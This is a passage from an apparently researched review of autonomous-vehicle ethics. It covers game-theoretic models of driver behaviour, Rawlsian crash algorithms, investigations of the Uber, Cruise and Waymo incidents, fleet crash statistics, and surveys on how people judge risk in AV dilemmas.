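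The angle may not measure character, either. In one recorded merge, the driver in the main lane first appeared egoistic, became more prosocial about three seconds later as she dropped back, and became egoistic again once the other car had merged. A person's concern for others probably does not change that fast. She may have dropped back for her own safety, which could produce the same angle as kindness. Across the recordings, merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, but this too may have more to do with their lane than with their personalities. The cause hardly matters for prediction as long as the angle fits, but it matters more if an AV treats people differently because of their angle.

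An AV that can recognise considerate drivers has a reason to pull out in front of them. In the left-turn simulation, the altruistic driver lost time and the selfish drivers did not. If a whole fleet drove this way, much of the time its passengers saved would come from considerate people. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that designers may want to make an AV prosocial, but they also say that it could become more competitive when merging, or that the user could set its angle. Letting the user set the angle would let a passenger decide how much weight the AV gives to a stranger's time.

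The patent *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2024), which MIT applied for, covers estimating the angle and solving the game. *Drive with SVO* (2026) applies social value orientation to an AV's own decisions, with the aim of making it interact with people more like a human driver would.

### Gratitude and betrayal

A fixed angle leaves out what people owe each other because of what has already happened. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with an experiment called the trust game. The first player receives $100 and may give any part of it back to the experimenter, who triples that part and passes it to the second player. The second player may then return as much as he likes to the first. If she gives back $50, he receives $150. If he then returns $75, she ends up with $125 and he keeps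 $75.

If both players care only about money, he returns nothing. She expects this, so she gives nothing. Real people usually give money in both roles, and many think it wrong for him to keep everything after she trusted him. Social value orientation does not capture this well. A second player with an angle of 45° values both people's money equally, so he has no preference about how to divide the $150. He would keep it all at 44° and return it all at 46°. His choice would be the same if she had found the first $50 on the street.

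Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a modeller cannot simply add concern for others to the payoffs and then solve the game. Whether a player ought to care about someone depends on how that person has acted, which the modeller learns only by analysing the game. They describe a method that solves the game, changes the players' preferences in light of the solution, and solves it again. In the trust game, the second player then wants the first to get back at least the $50 she gave.

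The same problem arises on the road. Suppose an oncoming driver slows down to let one AV turn, and three more AVs follow it through the gap. An AV that weighs only time gained and lost has no reason to treat her favour differently from a gap that opened by chance. The revised method does not yet help, because it works only for two players who can both see everything relevant. Traffic usually involves more than two players, and some may be hidden, for example by parked vans.

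Conitzer and colleagues also found that a standard game diagram leaves out the difference between doing harm and allowing it. In their example, a train will kill one person unless somebody diverts it, in which case it will kill someone else. The diagram has two branches with one death on each, so it gives no reason to prefer either. They propose labelling one action at each decision as the passive one. An AV designer would have to decide whether the passive action is holding speed, staying in lane or braking.

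### Norms that make everyone better off

Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, thinks the problem starts with how designers usually use game theory. A utility function can include concern for everyone, but in practice it tends to represent one agent's own expected reward. His example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and three years if both testify. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other serves four years. Each is better off testifying whatever the other does, so both testify and serve three years instead of one.

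According to Kuipers, people often escape such traps because they trust each other. Trust lets people cooperate, which makes a society richer. Morality, law and conventions such as driving on the right encourage people to be trustworthy. A robot that exploits every weakness it finds would damage this trust, so Kuipers wants robots to follow social norms.

A traffic light has this effect in the crossing game. If it gives priority to the pedestrian half the time and to the AV half the time, nobody crashes and each gets an average payoff of 0.5, compared with zero in the mixed equilibrium. As long as each expects the other to go on green, neither gains by going on red. The convention of driving on the right is stable for the same reason.

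But the light loses this property if the AV always stops for someone in the road. A pedestrian who ignores a red light then gets 1 instead of 0 and takes no risk. This is more like the prisoner's dilemma, in which people can gain by breaking a norm that everyone else keeps. Whether AVs freeze in city traffic therefore depends on how many people refrain from exploiting them and how well the police enforce the rules. In trust game experiments, people cooperated more than a purely selfish analysis predicted, which is a reason to doubt the most pessimistic predictions about AVs.

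Kuipers's argument does not determine which norm an AV should follow. If pedestrians always waited for cars, nobody would crash, but the people in cars would get all the benefit. Choosing between safe norms requires some view about fairness.

### Maximin in a crash

*A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) applies John Rawls's view of fairness to unavoidable collisions. Rawls argued that people who did not know what position in society they would have would choose rules that made the worst-off people as well off as possible. In Leben's algorithm, the AV estimates each person's chance of survival under each action, then uses maximin, the principle of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

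Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a case where four pedestrians stumble into the road. The car can brake and still hit them, or swerve into a wall and probably kill its passenger.

| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 |

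The lowest chance of survival for anyone involved is 0.05 if the AV brakes and 0.01 if it swerves, so it brakes. The expected number of deaths is then about 3.8, compared with about 1.0 if it swerved. If the two probabilities were swapped, the AV would swerve. An AV could hardly estimate survival accurately enough to tell these two cases apart in the moment before a crash, yet the difference determines whether it endangers one person or four.

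Someone might object that Leben's maximin rule rewards people for being fragile, since it protects the person most likely to die. Leben replies that such dilemmas are rare, so nobody would gain by giving up a helmet or seat belt that helps in every other crash. Another objection is that the rule lets too many people die. He replies that people might accept it if they did not know who they would be, and that any rule applied consistently leads to some surprising results. The point about helmets is convincing, but the second reply is weaker, because bad results are not made acceptable by the fact that every rule has some.

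In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Keeling rejects Leben's proposal. Rawls's argument concerns primary goods, things that everyone has reason to want. Keeling accepts that survival is one but doubts that a probability of survival is. People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would therefore be choosing between gambles, and it is not clear that they would use maximin.

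Keeling also relies on the Archimedean property, a standard assumption about rational choice. It implies that a small enough risk of a bad outcome is worth taking for a near-certain excellent one, rather than settling for an outcome only slightly better than the bad one. Maximin violates this. Suppose that braking would give each of 100 people a 0.05 chance of survival, while swerving would give one of them a 0.04 chance and the other 99 a 0.99 chance. Maximin requires the AV to brake, with 95 expected deaths, although swerving would lead to about two. Someone who did not know which of the 100 people she was would have strong reason to want the car to swerve.

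Leben's way of breaking ties raises a further problem. Suppose an AV must endanger either its passenger or four pedestrians, and anyone it endangers has a 0.01 chance of survival. As Philosophical Disquisitions describes it, the algorithm eliminates the tied values and compares what is left. If it eliminates every 0.01 at once, only equal chances of 0.99 remain, and the AV chooses at random between one likely death and four. If it eliminates them one at a time, it saves the four. Keeling identifies the one-at-a-time version as leximin, a rule economists and philosophers already knew, and notes that it saves the larger number when everyone's chances are known.

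In his book *Ethics for Robots*, Leben defends maximin as a solution to the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms. He argues that engineers should try to solve that problem directly rather than imitate human moral psychology, which gives him a reason to discount objections based only on intuition. But this reason doesn't answer the case with 100 people, which is about what self-interested people would choose. Maximin may still be useful alongside other principles, and some later planners include it as one term in a cost function.

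### Payoffs and missing players

The pedestrians in Leben's case are called players, but only the AV makes a choice. Game theory is more useful where people can respond, because it can reveal consequences that a risk score for one car would miss. Millard-Ball gives the example of 70,000 spectators leaving the Super Bowl. Each tells her AV to arrive just as she reaches the kerb, so it circles the block slowly until then. Although one car doing this is only a nuisance, 70,000 would bring the streets to a standstill. No individual owner has a reason to stop, so a city would have to change the incentives, perhaps by charging cars that circle without passengers.

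But the modeller has to supply the payoffs. Schwarting and colleagues learned theirs from human drivers, which is sensible for predicting people but doesn't show that drivers' habits are fair. The payoffs in the crossing game were arbitrary. Reducing the penalty for a crash from 99 to 9 would raise each side's chance of going in the mixed equilibrium from 1% to 10%, and collisions from one in 10,000 encounters to one in 100.

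The modeller also decides who counts as a player. The crossing game leaves out the passengers of a bus stuck behind the AV and the residents who would like a quieter street. The choice of players even affects what counts as a problem. Camara and Fox treat a frozen AV as an engineering problem, while Millard-Ball thinks the same advantage for pedestrians could lead cities to build streets around people on foot. They largely agree about how pedestrians and AVs would behave but disagree about whether slower cars would be a failure, which cannot be determined from the game's equilibrium.

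## 2018 onward: what crashes and fleet records show

The crossing games assume that an AV has identified the pedestrian. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman it had never identified as a pedestrian. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

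### The last six seconds in Tempe

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the sequence of events in the crash from the car's own data. The report is by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for her | Software's prediction or action |
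|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and moving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round her |
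| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | Employee takes the wheel |

The software predicted where an object would go from its recent movement and the usual goal of that kind of object. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along it. But whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the woman's movement history as she walked across the road. An unknown object had no usual goal either, so the software assumed it would stay where it was.

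Correctly labeling the victim as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that they would cross only if it tracked them consistently as pedestrians. In effect, Uber had used a traffic rule to predict how people would behave. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its employees reported occasionally encountering people crossing between junctions.

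### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, or until the employee took over, while it checked the danger and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

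The length of this delay is a tuning parameter, a number that engineers adjust until a system behaves acceptably. It is also a moral choice, because it trades one group's safety for another's. To use invented numbers, suppose a needless emergency stop has an average harm of 0.001, mainly to people in the car behind, while waiting a second when the danger is real adds 0.5 to the harm done to a pedestrian. If p is the share of alarms that are real, braking at once is better when

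p × 0.5 > (1 − p) × 0.001,

which is true if more than about one alarm in 500 is real. With these numbers, a delay makes sense only if almost every alarm is false or if someone else will brake.

Uber relied on its employee to brake. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully as late as two seconds before impact. But the software did not warn her when the delay began and sounded an alarm only when it ended, 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. In late 2017 Uber had also cut the staff in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

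Removing the delay alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. Because the software limited how quickly braking could increase, the car needed more than a second to reach full permitted braking. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's data, a car that started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, with about a third of the energy of the actual crash. Uber had also programmed the software not to use maximum permitted braking when this would make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

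Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that a standard car avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

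The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but it objected to Uber combining the delay with other choices that removed protection. After the crash, Uber dropped the delay, let the car brake to soften a collision and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so this does not show that the original worry about false alarms was baseless.

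### The pull-over in San Francisco

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the engineering firm Exponent found that the driverless car had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman and the other vehicle before they collided. But after the Cruise car hit her too, it classified that collision as a side impact.

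That classification determined what the car did next. It stopped, then began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres), according to Fortune (2024). Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was (Carrier Management, 2024).

Pulling over after a minor side impact is usually sensible because it clears the lane. The danger came from basing the manoeuvre only on the most likely classification of the crash and ignoring the chance that someone was under the car. Even if that chance had been only 1%, staying still would have been better, since blocking traffic for a few minutes does much less harm than dragging a person.

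Cruise had hired Exponent, as well as a law firm to review Cruise's dealings with regulators. Both firms excluded safety engineering from their reports, so Koopman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, used the reports to reconstruct the events and draw the safety lessons himself (Koopman, 2024).

### Counting crashes across a fleet

The Tempe and San Francisco crashes show how particular designs failed, but not how often driverless cars crash compared with human drivers. Waymo has the most useful record because it publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

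Waymo's own peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million rider-only miles. It compares rates for eleven crash types with human benchmarks derived from police-reported crashes and state data on miles driven. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 82% fewer cyclist and motorcycle crashes.

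The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body, analyzed crash reports from 2021 to 2024. For most of this period, companies had to report even minor scrapes as crashes, while about half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted a crash that set off an airbag, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

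IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 200 crashes over that distance. If crashes occur independently, a count of 64 gives a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 75% for the reduction. This interval reflects only chance variation, not errors in deciding which crashes to count. Even if the researchers had missed as many reportable Waymo crashes as they found, Waymo's rate would still be 36% below the human one.

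Waymo now makes a larger claim. According to EVwire, the company says its cars had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026. It says they had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or 45 fewer crashes. Those two figures imply about 48 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. With so few actual crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%. The reduction is probably large, but two or three more serious crashes would change the percentage noticeably.

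Deaths are even rarer. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet that was no safer would have about an 11% chance of driving 220 million miles without one. This difficulty in proving safety by mileage led Mobileye's engineers to look for formal guarantees.

A fair comparison must also match where the cars drive. On Waymo's safety page, the human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Moving cars from San Francisco to Phoenix would therefore lower the expected number of crashes even if the software stayed the same.

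IIHS mainly criticizes the public data, because companies must report crashes but not mileage. Nobody outside Cruise or Amazon's Zoox could therefore calculate those companies' crash rates, and IIHS says the reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the safety bar set by human drivers "way too low". Waymo said the IIHS study confirmed its own peer-reviewed analyses. That response addresses doubts about Waymo's calculations but not Streetsblog's objection, because the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and a car can beat it while driving worse than a careful person.

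### The modelled driver in Santa Monica

Waymo has also compared its software with a careful driver, but only in a model. At about 8.30 am on 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and her injuries were minor. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. In a statement quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company said that a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model.

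If the model is right, this is a substantial benefit, because a car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one moving at 6 mph. The result depends on a small difference in timing. If both drivers approach at 17 mph and brake at 8 m/s², the AV needs to start braking only about a quarter of a second before the human to account for the whole difference in speed.

The comparison is much less favourable to the AV if the human driver approaches more slowly. A person who reacted as late and braked as hard as the modelled driver, but was travelling at 12 mph, would have stopped before reaching the girl. A careful driver might well have slowed down because there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. If "this same situation" includes the speed of 17 mph, the model tests how the AV reacted to the girl and leaves out its earlier choice of speed.

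According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether a Waymo car that struck a child had shown "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. NHTSA also planned to examine whether Waymo's cars kept to speed limits near schools and what the car did after the impact.

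Even the speed limit is in dispute. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably breaking a 15 mph school-zone limit moments before the crash. The NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) puts the collision itself in a 25 mph area. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. A November 2026 Reuters report on Waymo mentioned NHTSA's investigation without giving a result.

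After the impact, the car behaved more safely than Cruise's had. According to the NTSB account quoted by Santa Monica Lookout, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. A Waymo employee in Michigan called emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb.

Comparing a car's actions in a crash with what a human driver would have done is reasonable in principle, and the result can count against the company. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the Tempe crash. An analysis commissioned by General Motors found that a human would have done better than the Cruise car, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The NTSB also explained its assumptions in detail. It allowed for the curve before the crash site, where even an attentive driver might not have looked towards the woman, and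 tested the Volvo's brakes on that road. Peer review of Waymo's general model does not establish that the inputs for Santa Monica were right.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The law applies even when no child is visible, because one may run out from behind the bus. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were breaking this law. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, lists 19 violations recorded by the Austin school district and six by Atlanta's public schools. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

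In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. The recall was a software update, which Waymo said it had finished installing on 17 November. But on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus as students were getting on, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the update.

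Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The update did not stop the violations altogether, but it may have helped even though most of the counted incidents came after it, because the fleet may have driven more miles afterwards and schools may have watched more closely. The number of violations per stopped bus that the cars encountered would be a better measure of its effect.

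The defect let cars pass a bus after slowing or stopping, so in those cases they had responded to something and then moved on too soon. NHTSA has yet to determine why. An update can correct thousands of cars at once, which no company could do with thousands of human drivers, but if the update fails, every car keeps the same fault.

These violations hardly affect the crash statistics. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. But if each illegal pass had a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a child, the chance of no collision in 25 passes would still be about 97.5%, so we can infer little from the lack of collisions about how dangerous each pass was.

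### The same average from different decisions

Uber's record before the Tempe crash also did not reveal a flaw in its software, which discarded a person's past movements whenever it reclassified that person. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Other vehicles hit the Uber cars in 33 of these, and no Uber car hit a pedestrian. On the Tempe route alone, the cars had driven an 11.2-mile loop 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles.

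A fleet average can show that replacing human driving with a particular fleet, on particular roads, reduces crashes. The evidence for this is now strong for Waymo, and it is the right kind of evidence for a government deciding whether to allow the service. But the average does not show that any one decision was acceptable, because different sets of decisions can produce the same average.

Where human drivers would have 100 crashes, one fleet might prevent 68 and cause no new ones, while another might prevent 80 but cause 12 new ones, perhaps by passing stopped buses or approaching schools too fast. Both fleets would have 32 crashes, and their operators could advertise a 68% reduction. But the second fleet's 12 new crashes would involve people who would have been safe with human drivers. To tell the two fleets apart, investigators would have to reconstruct individual crashes, as the NTSB did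 in Tempe, and work out what a careful driver would have done well before the emergency began.

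## 2019 onward: how people judge risk instead of certain harm

Regulators can't learn from crash records which of two fleets with the same crash rate the public would accept, so researchers have tried to find out by asking people. Early surveys described crashes in which it was certain who would die. Later experiments gave participants probabilities, which are closer to what a planner has to work with.

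### Choices between certain deaths

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save one pedestrian.

People were less keen to own such a car. Participants who imagined riding with a relative rated how likely they were to buy each kind of AV, on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for an AV that would sacrifice them both and 50 for one that would protect them. In another survey, the median was 59 for an AV free of government rules on such choices and 21 for one the government required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring the sacrifice could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed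 adoption of a safer technology.

The Moral Machine, the online survey that D'Amato and colleagues criticise, was far larger. Krügel's doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), reports almost 40 million judgements from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw 13 unavoidable crashes per session and chose who would die in each. Worldwide, they strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of East Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a cluster made up mainly of Central and South American countries.

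The visitors were volunteers who could take part as often as they liked, so even a sample this large may not represent the public. They also had to favour one side. In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) studied attitudes to leaving such a choice to chance instead.

A survey about certain deaths also cannot show how people weigh the probability of a crash against its severity. An article from the thesis, which Krügel and Uhl (2024) published under the same title, gives an example. One option has a 1 in 2 chance of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 3 chance of killing two. The expected deaths are

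1/2 × 1 = 0.50
1/3 × 2 ≈ 0.67.

The option with fewer expected deaths is also more likely to kill somebody. A person who would always choose one certain death over two could reasonably pick either option. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios left out uncertainty.

### Staying in the lane

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) described a pedestrian who suddenly appears in front of a car. If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of hitting her. If it swerves, it will miss her but may hit a bystander on the pavement. Some participants learned that this chance was 50%, and others that the car could not estimate it.

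The experiment had 872 participants. *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that nobody chose to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%. When both risks were 50%, participants still found staying on course more acceptable. When the bystander's risk was unknown, about 70% wanted the car to stay on course. Kahl's review, *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), adds that participants who did not know the bystander's risk preferred an AV to stay on course even with an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian, but did not have this preference for human drivers.

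A planner that only minimised expected deaths would treat two 50% risks as equal. It would also swerve to avoid an 80% risk unless it estimated an even higher risk to the bystander. Participants therefore gave some weight to staying in lane for its own sake. The press release suggests that staying follows the normal rules of driving and gives better control, which resembles Davnall's (2019) case for emergency stops. But the stated probabilities should already account for control, so it cannot explain the preference at 50% each unless participants doubted the numbers. They may have objected to moving the danger onto someone who was safe on the pavement.

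Meder and colleagues then asked 766 people what an AV should have done once the outcome was known. If the AV had stayed in its lane, their answers were the same whether or not it hit someone. If it had swerved, their answers depended partly on luck, with about 40% favouring swerving when the AV missed everyone and fewer than 20% when it hit someone.

Each manoeuvre in these experiments endangered one person, so the experiments do not show how many people would have to be in danger before participants gave up the default.

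### Five people at a lower risk

*Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) describes three studies, with 1,011 Americans in total, that varied the probability of harm when one option endangered more people than the other. According to Krügel's thesis, 92% would divert the trolley from five people to one in the standard trolley case, and 91% would do so when the five had a 1% chance of escaping.

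As the chance of escape rose, fewer people chose to divert the trolley. At an 80% chance of escape, the five faced a 20% risk of dying together, so expected deaths were 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same as if the trolley hit the single person. At that point, 49% chose to divert it, as one would expect if participants cared about both probability and the number of deaths. Unlike Meder's participants, they showed no clear preference for the default when expected deaths were equal, perhaps because drivers are used to staying in their lane and people have no similar habit with trolleys.

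Krügel and Uhl then replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car in a narrowing lane. The car had to endanger either one road worker, with a 1% chance of an accident, or five workers, with a chance between 0.2% and 1%. Participants answered virtually the same way as they had for the trolley. This is evidence against the idea that people's moral judgements change abruptly when risk replaces certainty. It does not refute Nyholm and Smids's philosophical point, because people may apply the same reasoning to both situations when they ought not to. Participants also could not choose to divide the risk between the two sides.

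### Positioning a car between two others

In their 2024 article, Krügel and Uhl did offer such an option. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users and let them move it left or right in 99 steps. Each participant saw one of 29 situations, which differed in who was on either side and in whether participants were asked to imagine themselves inside the car. The total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

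Suppose the AV carries one passenger, the car on the left holds five people, and the car on the right holds one. With invented probabilities per million trips, the choice might look like this.

| AV's position | Hits the car with five | Hits the car with one | Risk to AV's passenger | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Further right | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 7 |

Moving right causes more collisions but fewer deaths, and puts the AV's own passenger in more danger. On average, participants moved the AV towards the car with fewer people. In the trend Krügel and Uhl fitted to the answers, an empty AV between a car with five people and a car with one would keep about 61 steps from the fuller car, where 50 is roughly the middle. When participants imagined themselves inside the AV, the figure was about 58, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically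 significant.

People were therefore willing to accept a little more risk for the benefit of strangers, which is surprising given Bonnefon's results. They also seem to have known they were taking more risk, since 99 of 108 participants in a follow-up correctly answered that the middle was safest for the AV. Krügel and Uhl compare accepting the extra risk to rescuing a child from a burning building, which people may be more willing to do if they have a chance of surviving.

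Still, nobody's safety was at stake. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the experiment with participants who lose money when "their" car crashes. The sample is also less representative than it looks. In a preprint of the same article, Krügel and Uhl (2022) report excluding more than half of the 4,104 people who started the survey because they failed at least one of two comprehension questions. Among those who remained, participants who solved a short reasoning puzzle gave the fuller car more room when the AV was empty, so excluding people who struggled with the questions may have raised the average amount of room given to that car.

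Driving habits may have affected the answers too. Participants moved the AV about four steps less when the fuller car was on the right. The preprint suggests this may come from the German rule that drivers in a traffic jam must leave a path for emergency vehicles beside the far left lane. A planner that copied the answers would copy this habit as if it were a moral preference.

In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared the preferences of almost 11,000 participants in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed severity as well as probability, and people no longer favoured themselves as passengers. The countries differed much less than they had in the Moral Machine. This agreement could make international standards easier to write, though people in all eight countries could be making the same mistake.

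### How much risk people accept for themselves

In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked Americans to program an AV that could either hit a wall, endangering its driver, or carry on towards five pedestrians. In an experiment with 94 people, the chance of serious injury ranged from 10% to 90% but was always the same for the driver and the pedestrians. Participants chose the wall less often as this shared risk rose, even though hitting the wall always minimised expected injuries by endangering one person instead of five.

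Another 111 people set the risk to pedestrians at which the AV should switch to the wall. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it. If the driver faced a 50% risk, an AV that counted every injury equally would switch once the pedestrians' risk passed 10%. Someone who set the threshold at 30% would be giving the driver's injury three times the weight of a pedestrian's. This may help explain why people give up some of their own safety in routine traffic but refuse to buy a car that would certainly kill them.

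More realistic settings produce some of the same preferences. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had people drive in virtual reality and choose between two lanes with different obstacles. The participants' choices mostly fitted utilitarianism, but they had to pick one lane and could not move over slightly, as a real driver might.

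*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports experts' views on ordinary traffic. The experts stressed reducing risk and protecting vulnerable road users. Some would let an AV break the speed limit to match surrounding traffic when obeying it would be more dangerous. D'Amato and colleagues reject this unless a collision is imminent.

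In 2026 Tolksdorf and colleagues used a simulation rather than a survey, and their planner similarly took on risk. It reduced overall risk the most when it balanced the risks of all road users, which put its own AV in slightly more danger. They consider this consistent with how people drive.

### Blame and demanded safety

People also care about what an AV does after a collision, even when it has no effect on injuries. Krügel's thesis describes a study of 1,138 Americans who chose between two courses of action for an AV. In some versions, the AV would stop, call the police and record the accident after one of the possible collisions but not after the other. This behaviour significantly changed which course people chose, even though every collision was fatal whatever the AV did afterwards. A planner that scored only expected harm would not take this behaviour into account.

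Blame depends on who else could have acted. Kahl reviews experiments by Edmond Awad and colleagues in which a car has two drivers, one in control and the other expected to step in if the first makes a mistake. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, as in Tempe, participants tended to blame the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public might react too weakly to the machine's part in such crashes. Kahl worries that manufacturers of systems that watch over a human driver could respond by making the systems intervene less, because a wrong intervention attracts more blame than a missed one.

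These experiments compare machines with people. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) does too, covering human drivers, ordinary AVs and AVs with human-like features. Whether people blame a machine differently for following a rule than for following a calculation is a separate question, and Meder's experiment on hindsight offers only indirect evidence. People judged staying in lane much the same after a crash, but they judged a swerve more harshly when it ended badly. Staying in lane can be a fixed rule that needs no estimates, but it is also a different manoeuvre from swerving, so the result may have nothing to do with how the software chose between them. A better test would describe the same swerve and victim to everyone, then tell half the participants that the AV had followed a rule and the other half that it had calculated the risks.

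It is also hard to give one figure for how much safer than human drivers people demand that AVs be. Mobileye's engineers assumed a factor of a thousand, but that number did not come from a survey. Kahl argues that people might demand more than a small improvement because they lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes a similar mistake, and because they overrate their own driving. A driver who believes she has 50% fewer crashes than average will see no benefit in an AV that has 40% fewer.

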